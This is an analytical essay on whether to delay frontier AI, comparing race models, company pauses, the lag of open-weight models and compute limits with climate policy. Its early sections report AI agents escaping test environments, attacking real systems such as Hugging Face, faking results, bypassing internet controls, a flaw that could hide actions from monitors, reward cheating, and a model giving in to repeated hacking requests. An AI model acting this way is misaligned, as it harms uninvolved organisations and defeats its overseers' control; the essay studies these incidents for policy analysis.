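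The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of the first three cases and about seven to discover the fourth, although the evidence was in its own test records. Someone looking for misuse of an open-weight model on other people's computers would have no such records to search.

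Anthropic also revised its interpretation of the records. In July it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have relied on the models' statements about their beliefs. The new interpretation is more worrying because correcting a false instruction would not be enough to fix the problem.

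Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the fixes. Software now blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed and the task solvable, and to tell the model what it must not touch. But one of the new monitors, which reviews models' reasoning after a run, would still have missed the Mythos 5 case.

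On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately granted internet access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Like other incident counts, this one doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

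In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, learning about a technology without using it harms nobody. These incidents contradict that assumption, because tests of unreleased AI models damaged organisations that had no part in the tests. Holding back a release while researchers learn therefore doesn't remove the danger, and the tests need their own safeguards.

One of METR's investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The incident revealed a danger before it caused a catastrophe, and people who prefer to wait are counting on such warnings. It is uncertain whether they will continue. Better monitoring should produce more of them, but a system that is better at recognising tests could produce fewer without being any safer. A year without warnings is therefore reassuring only if someone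 would have noticed a problem had there been one.

### Copies, reruns and one Earth

Researchers can copy an AI system, run it thousands of times and change one detail at a time. Climate scientists have only one Earth, so they can rerun the twentieth century without coal only in a computer model.

Anthropic used this advantage to study its incidents by restarting the models from saved points in the records and editing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself in the original incident when it realised that its target was real. Only the reruns showed that this may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most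 of them.

Developers can also undo part of a model's training before release. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that an unreleased model was learning to cheat for rewards, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. It later trained another model on 80 flawed tasks to see what cheating would lead to. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. Developers could use deliberately flawed models to estimate what share of harmful models a test detects. However, a model trained to misbehave may be easier to detect than one that learned to misbehave by accident.

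Reruns are especially useful for rare behaviour. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is crude because the runs used different models and tasks. At that rate, a tester would have a 4% chance of seeing the problem in 1,000 runs and a 95% chance in 70,000. However, more runs don't help if the model recognises each one as a test. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that problems this serious were present.

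The results also become outdated. A finding about Mythos 5 may not apply to the model that replaces it, whereas physicists can still use carbon dioxide measurements from 50 years ago. Sometimes researchers can't get a copy of the model to test. METR could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it as part of its repairs.

So copying a system strengthens the case for a short delay to test what it can do, but is less useful for learning how it behaves once it thinks a test is over. Copying is least useful for studying human misuse, because nobody can copy a criminal group and rerun its decisions. Criminals can also copy and rerun an open-weight model, and practise getting around its safeguards unobserved as often as they like.

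## Race models and the record of pauses and agreements

If one developer or government restricts its AI work, its rivals may do the same, carry on as before or speed up. None of these responses can occur in Pindyck's model, which has only one government.

### Free riding and racing

Suppose two countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut gives each country a benefit of 2. If both cut, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. But whatever the other does, a country saves 3 and loses only 2 by not cutting, so neither cuts.

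Now suppose the same numbers apply to AI, where a country that holds back gives up benefits but reduces the danger to both. If it holds back alone, it also loses its lead, worth 4, to its rival.

| | Cutting emissions | Holding back on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries do it | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one country does it | −1 for that country, 2 for the other | −5 for that country, 6 for the other |
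| Neither does it | 0 each | 0 each |

Each country does better to refuse in both the climate case and the AI race, but the temptation is much stronger in the AI race. A country that breaks a joint agreement gains 1 in the climate case and 5 in the AI case.

Remedies that might work for the climate may therefore be too weak for AI. Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that when no authority can enforce a treaty, many countries will stay in it only if it achieves little. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus proposed a way round this in which members agree on a carbon price and put a tariff on imports from countries that stay out. In the example, a penalty of just over 1 would sustain the climate agreement, but the AI agreement would need one of more than 5. A tariff might not be a large enough penalty, though losing access to advanced chips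 could be.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing makes companies less willing to delay. In the model, three labs each decide how much computing power to spend on making their AI systems more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety work, so delay lowers the danger. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. For small risks, the cumulative hazard is about the same as the probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

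Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083, and free riding accounts for 0.005, since each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for the other 0.075. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule stretches this to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If only one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow a little and the risk is still 57%.

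The contest's large share follows partly from the model's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to whatever value makes the labs choose that speed. With a 25% risk at full speed, the contest explains 44% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it, compared with 65% in the main scenario. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes the labs race at the assumed speed.

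### What rivals know about each other

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, so e measures the enmity between teams.

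If nobody knows how able any team is, all n teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

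If everyone knows every team's ability, the ablest team always wins. It lowers its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2, which means the largest possible gap in ability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

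| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the forest example, the owner waits to get more information, but in the race model more information adds to the danger. These results are compatible because the forest owner learns about the value at stake, while the teams learn about each other. In practice it is hard to provide one kind of information without the other. If a test showing that a model can break into computers is published, society learns about the danger, but rivals also learn how far ahead the model's developer is.

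Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that share the risk of a disaster, and found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This differs from Armstrong's result, probably because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, whereas firms that have agreed to go slowly need to notice if one of them speeds up.

Who suffers when something goes wrong also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback in which only they lose their gains. This assumption suits a faulty product, where the danger gives a company some reason to be careful, but not a catastrophe where most of the victims took no part in the race.

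### Fear of being overtaken

Competition also reduces the value of waiting. Suppose a company can invest 100 in a project and will learn next year whether it is worth 150 or 70, with equal odds. Investing now gains 10 on average. Ignoring interest, waiting gains 25 on average, because the company then invests only if the project is worth 150. But if there is a 60% chance that a rival takes the project first, waiting also gains only 10. If the chance is any higher, the company does better to invest now, before it knows what the project is worth.

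Steven Grenadier showed in *Option Exercise Games* (2002) that with enough competitors the value of waiting almost disappears, and firms invest nearly as soon as a project breaks even. Helen Weeds found an exception in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), where two firms compete for a patent. In some cases they rush as Grenadier's firms do, but in others both wait even longer than a single firm would, because each knows that starting would set off a patent race. AI developers have not been waiting for each other in this way.

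Competition makes waiting less valuable to a developer, but not to society. A year of testing would reveal as much about a dangerous system whether three companies were racing to build it or only one was. When a developer says it would lose too much by waiting, that is evidence about its rivals, not about whether waiting would be useful to society.

### One country's choice for everyone

Solar geoengineering resembles AI more closely than emissions do. A country would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of sunlight and cool the planet. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year to offset the warming projected for this century, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford alone. He calls such a country a "free driver". It can impose its choice on all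 the others, whereas the problem with emissions is that too few countries act.

If other countries can't easily reverse the cooling, the world gets as much as the country that wants the most. Suppose ten countries of equal population want 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of cooling. Without any rules, all of them get 10. Weitzman proposes a vote, with a higher bar for increases if too much cooling is worse than too little. If each unit too many does three times as much harm as each unit too few, an increase should need the support of three quarters of the population. Eight of the ten countries would vote to go from 2 to 3 units, but only seven to go from 3 to 4, so the vote settles on 3. By his formula, the total loss at 10 units is more than three times the loss at 3, and also greater than the loss with no cooling.

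Releasing a dangerous AI model has the same structure. If nine developers keep such a model private and the tenth publishes its own, everyone is exposed to the consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each programme independently had a 2% chance of releasing something dangerous, the chance of at least one such release would be 77%.

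Most of those programmes could never afford to train a frontier model, which makes AI easier to govern than geoengineering. But AI is harder to govern in other ways. The cooling from particles released by the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo was gone within a couple of years, whereas nobody can recall a published model. Weitzman's vote also works partly because geoengineering is so cheap that countries don't have to agree on how to share the cost. Countries that hold back AI give up benefits they want, so they would again have to argue about who gives up how much. Weitzman calls his proposal naive, since there are few precedents for binding international votes.

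### When both sides fear the same catastrophe

In Armstrong's model, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when enmity is at its highest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets a disaster be much worse than any defeat, and finds that a pause can then be in each country's own interest. Two countries choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 in the most hostile case, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The payoffs below follow from the paper's equations for two evenly matched countries, when a small lead is usually enough to win.

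| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You race and your rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| You pause and your rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

Each country should race whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6, and pause whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each should do what it expects the other to do, so the problem is one of trust. If C is 4, for example, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could end civilisation will probably put C well above 1.6. In that case, the usual claim that a country must race because its rival will is incomplete, because the country should also pause if it expects its rival to pause.

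The model makes a pause look easier than it would be. Countries that "pause" in it still develop superintelligence, but with full precautions, and one of them still wins. A real moratorium would be worth less than 0.50 because it would postpone the prize. Countries also disagree about the risk. If a government thinks racing carries a 1% risk instead of 15%, with the same speed advantage, C has to be about 38 before that government will join a mutual pause.

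A country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If its rival would have an 80% chance of winning on equal terms, the weaker country will join a pause only if C is at least 3.1, while the leader will join even if C is close to zero. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in the laboratory, where participants chose unsafe development more readily when they were losing. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round.

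Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, citing open letters and polls from 2023 and the safety institutes set up afterwards by governments. More recent evidence is mixed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader who thinks this way is acting as if C were low.

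### Pauses that companies lifted

Companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company responded after its agents attacked Hugging Face. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, as it announced on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, and also halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators.

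OpenAI soon paused again. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent bypassed the controls on its internet access on 20 September. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with internet access barred. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

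These pauses produced useful information quickly. Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. But the company that lost money by pausing also decided when it was safe to resume. On 22 October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

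Little of what the companies gave up was irreversible, because they still had their computers, staff and models when they resumed. The main loss was a few weeks' progress. In Pindyck's example, restricting early and relaxing later is better than waiting if the government can recover about three quarters of the cost, and a pause of this length would easily meet that condition. However, the pauses were too short to show whether a company that stops for longer loses its lead, which is the loss that matters most in the race models.

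### Pledges and agreements

Companies have been less willing to promise pauses in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company in Grenadier's model would behave the same way, because waiting has value only when no competitor is about to overtake it. The promise of a pause is therefore weakest when the race is closest, which is also when companies have the most incentive to cut corners.

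In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

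On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the labs respond by doing more research to make their models more capable. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4%.

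Companies have so far accepted commitments that burden all of them about equally and leave their relative positions unchanged. A joint limit on the speed of research would help most in these models, but it might look like a cartel. Gan thinks competition law could distinguish an agreement on pace from one on prices or output. A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese governments' statements of 25 and 26 September, which announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither statement mentions a limit on development. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen the following week would take the dialogue further. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two sides to share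 ways of testing advanced models before release, but warned that their interests would not always coincide.

Whether such talks can help depends on how much the two governments fear a catastrophe. If C is 4, their trust in each other only has to exceed 31%, and an incident channel could provide some of it. If C is 1, each would race even if it trusted the other completely. Sharing test results might still change that, because a government that sees good evidence of danger may raise its estimate of the risk.

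### Can a restriction be undone?

Opponents of restrictions often cite nuclear power as evidence that restrictions last. Austria finished building a nuclear plant and then voted in 1978 not to switch it on, and it has never run. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987 and voted against new ones in 2011. American regulators approved no new reactor between 1978 and 2012, and by then the industry had lost much of its experience in building them. The two units they approved in Georgia in 2012 came into service about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

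Regulation was only one cause of this decline. American power companies were cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had risen. Still, the Austrian and Italian votes show that the public can keep a restriction in place for decades, whatever engineers learn in the meantime.

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic engineering experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The US government later relaxed its version as evidence grew that most of the work was safe. Researchers could start again almost at once because they had stayed in the field and their laboratories had stayed open.

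A short restriction on AI would be more like the moratorium on DNA experiments. Companies can store a model at almost no cost and use their chips for something else while they wait. But after ten years, the chips would be obsolete, the teams would have broken up, and voters might see AI the way they see nuclear power. How irreversible a restriction is therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts, and the pauses of 2026 are evidence only about the shortest restrictions.

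Voluntary pauses are also weak evidence about how easily laws are reversed. A company can lift its own pause in a day and has a strong incentive to do so. To repeal a statute, legislators have to act, often against people who benefit from it. Legislators do sometimes delay rules they have passed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earliest of those rules would have applied. But the rules cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions, not the training of frontier models, and postponing a rule is easier than repealing one that companies and the public have already adapted to.

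A government acting alone is better off with a restriction it can easily lift, because it can then respond to what it learns. In a treaty between rivals, however, each side has little reason to rely on a restriction that the other can drop overnight. In the two-country example, a country that holds back loses 5 if its partner quits. A treaty could instead bind both countries for a fixed period, such as two years, and then lapse unless they renewed it. Each would give up some freedom to respond to good news in exchange for some assurance that the other would not race ahead before the renewal date.

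## How fast capability spreads, compared with how slowly emissions build up

The effect of a two-year restriction depends on what everyone outside it can do in the meantime. This matters much less for carbon dioxide than for AI because emissions, unlike capabilities, add up.

Carbon accumulates slowly because the equipment that emits it lasts. A coal power station typically runs for about 40 years. In its 2022 report, the IPCC estimated that the world's existing fossil-fuel equipment would emit another 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it wears out, if its owners keep running it as they have. That is about 16 years of emissions at today's rate and enough to add 0.3 °C of warming.

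If a country responsible for a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions stopped emitting for a year, it would keep about 4 billion tonnes out of the air and lower eventual warming by about 0.002 °C. Its lower demand might make fuel cheaper and lead other countries to burn a little more, but most of the gain would last, and a second year would add as much again. But a dangerous AI capability arrives when the first developer succeeds, however long the others wait. The benefit of one developer's restraint therefore depends on how far behind the others are.

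### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure how fast capability spreads by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters stay with the developer. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. If the open model must score higher, the 2026 lag is six months.

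The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, and AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it ran few of them.

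More recent measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index of general capability. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer published the weights in November, but it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

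| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | Open models from April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
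| Raschka, general capability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

How far behind a model appears can depend more on the test than on the date. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, was 71 days behind on the index Raschka used. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and did so with this same Llama model. GLM-5.3 is half a year behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat two leading American models at finding known software flaws.

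Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests, and open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also found a lag of about four months. Its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because open-model developers make some of their progress by copying closed models, and Epoch AI's figures show the lag growing slightly.

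### The same ability for less money

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper to use. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, which means the price halved about every six months. AISI paired open models with Claude models and compared their costs, at the developers' advertised prices, on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and the matching Claude model $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and an older Claude model $12.50. The open model was between 2.5 and 45 times cheaper, depending on the pair.

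The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability also falls over time, but nobody knows precisely how fast. Ho and colleagues estimated that it halves every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over four years, it could fall by a factor of anywhere from 11 to almost 800.

Some followers have done better than even the fast end of that range. Epoch AI's table of models gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-5. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high with about an eleventh of that compute. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the saving over that time would be only 1.6-fold. The estimates of compute may be wrong, or the test scores may overstate Kimi's ability. Its developer may also have learned from the leading models, which would affect how much time a leader can gain by waiting.

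### When the leader waits alone

Suppose the leading developer stops for 12 months, and followers who work independently are four months behind. The followers reach the capability in month four, so the world gains about four months, not 12. If the leader delays by D months and the followers need L months to get there without it, then

months gained = the smaller of D and L

A pause shorter than the lag gains its full length, and any extra delay by the leader alone gains nothing.

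"The leader" in this example has to mean every company near the front. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of each other, and the models' scores on Epoch AI's index were less than 1.5 points apart, well within the margin of error. If just one of these companies had stopped, the world would have gained almost no time.

If all the leading companies stopped together, they would probably gain more than four months, because the measured lag describes followers who have a leader to learn from. Followers can train their models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. They also learn from the leader's success that an approach works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a capable open one four months later. If followers would need ten months to catch up without this help, a 12-month stop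 by the leaders would gain ten months.

Distillation may also leave followers weaker than their scores suggest. British and American government testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model failed at the hardest levels of attack, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. This could be because followers can copy only what the leader's public model will output. CAISI, the American body involved, had earlier judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

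Release dates also understate the lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better models internally, and that Chinese companies catch up while the American companies spend months testing before release. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it, a follower that matches it four months after the release is seven months behind. A stop in development could then gain seven months. But Interconnects adds that companies with faster release cycles may gain an advantage if improving AI comes to depend on data from users. In that case, a long delay by the leaders could speed up the followers.

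### Weights that nobody can withdraw

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor users, ban some of them, repair the model's safeguards or withdraw it. AISI notes that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

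Existing safeguards do little to make up for this. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. A government that waits until a dangerous model has been published before restricting it can therefore only try to stop people from using the copies.

The harm a copied model can do may fade even though the copy remains, at a rate that depends partly on how quickly people build defences. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser is no use against people who have installed the fix. A model that helps someone make a pathogen stays dangerous for longer, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much more time than updating a browser. With carbon dioxide, people can adapt to warming but cannot make the gas in the air stop trapping heat.

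### A window for defences

The main argument for a restriction that others will eventually get around is that it gives defenders time to prepare before criminals have the same capability without safeguards. But a delay by the leaders does not automatically create that time. The table assumes that the leaders would otherwise finish a system in month 0, and that a published copy follows four months after the system is finished.

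| What the leaders do | First system anywhere | First published copy | Defenders' time with the system before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on time and let defenders use it first | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Stop for 12 months while followers work independently | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |
| Stop for 12 months, and followers can only copy | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months |

If followers can develop the system on their own, stopping development is worse for defenders than building it and restricting who can use it, because defenders lose months they could have spent searching their own software for flaws with the best available tool. If followers can only copy, a stop gives everyone another year for preparations that don't need the new system. Building it on time also has dangers, as the break-in at Hugging Face during a test showed.

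Software companies can do a lot in four months. The code for a Firefox fix becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Shipping updates faster would leave attackers less time to do this.

Encryption takes much longer to replace. On 2 December 2026, three US security agencies said that recent advances by AI companies affect some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies expect criminals and hostile states to obtain such capabilities, and want to strengthen important systems first. But Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that the government has given its own agencies until 2035 to finish moving to encryption that quantum computers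 should not be able to break. The most valuable systems have earlier deadlines. A lead of four to seven months covers only a small part of that work, so the work has to start long before a dangerous capability appears.

The National Security Agency (NSA) recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be upgraded immediately. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Better encryption in 2035 will not protect the data they have copied by then, so some of the damage from slow preparation is irreversible.

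The alarm in December may have been exaggerated. The agencies themselves saw no immediate and widespread threat. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, points out that reviewers found no practical break of the encryption standards in use, and that Anthropic's new attack would need more computation than known ones. Anthropic had shown its results privately to several cryptographers before publishing them, which gave specialists a short time to check the discovery before everyone else could try to use it.

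### Few places to govern

AI is easier to restrict than carbon dioxide in one important respect, the number of sites and companies involved. Emissions come from more than a billion vehicles and from power stations, boilers and cement works in every country. Training a frontier model takes very large data centres, which only a few companies can afford, and chips that almost all come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could therefore check frontier training with far fewer visits than they would need to check emissions.

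Even published models can be hard to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it as a service. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the top score on a widely used index. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. People can also rent larger machines, and AISI put the cost of one simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 at about $46. Governments could therefore also work through companies that rent out computing power to check who is using a dangerous model and for what.

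There are also few companies that publish near-frontier models, and they sometimes delay or restrict access. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work. Axios adds that the company first gave access only to selected security partners. The lag therefore depends partly on followers' choices, which governments can influence.

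A limit on chips could delay the spread of a dangerous capability for longer than restraint by the leading developers. If governments held followers to a tenth of the compute that the capability needs today, better training methods would close that gap in 27 months on Ho and colleagues' central estimate, with an interval of 17 to 47 months. Yet Kimi K2.5 came close to matching GPT-5 in less than six months, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. If much of that speed came from distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, a limit on chips will gain years only if the leaders also keep followers from distilling their models.
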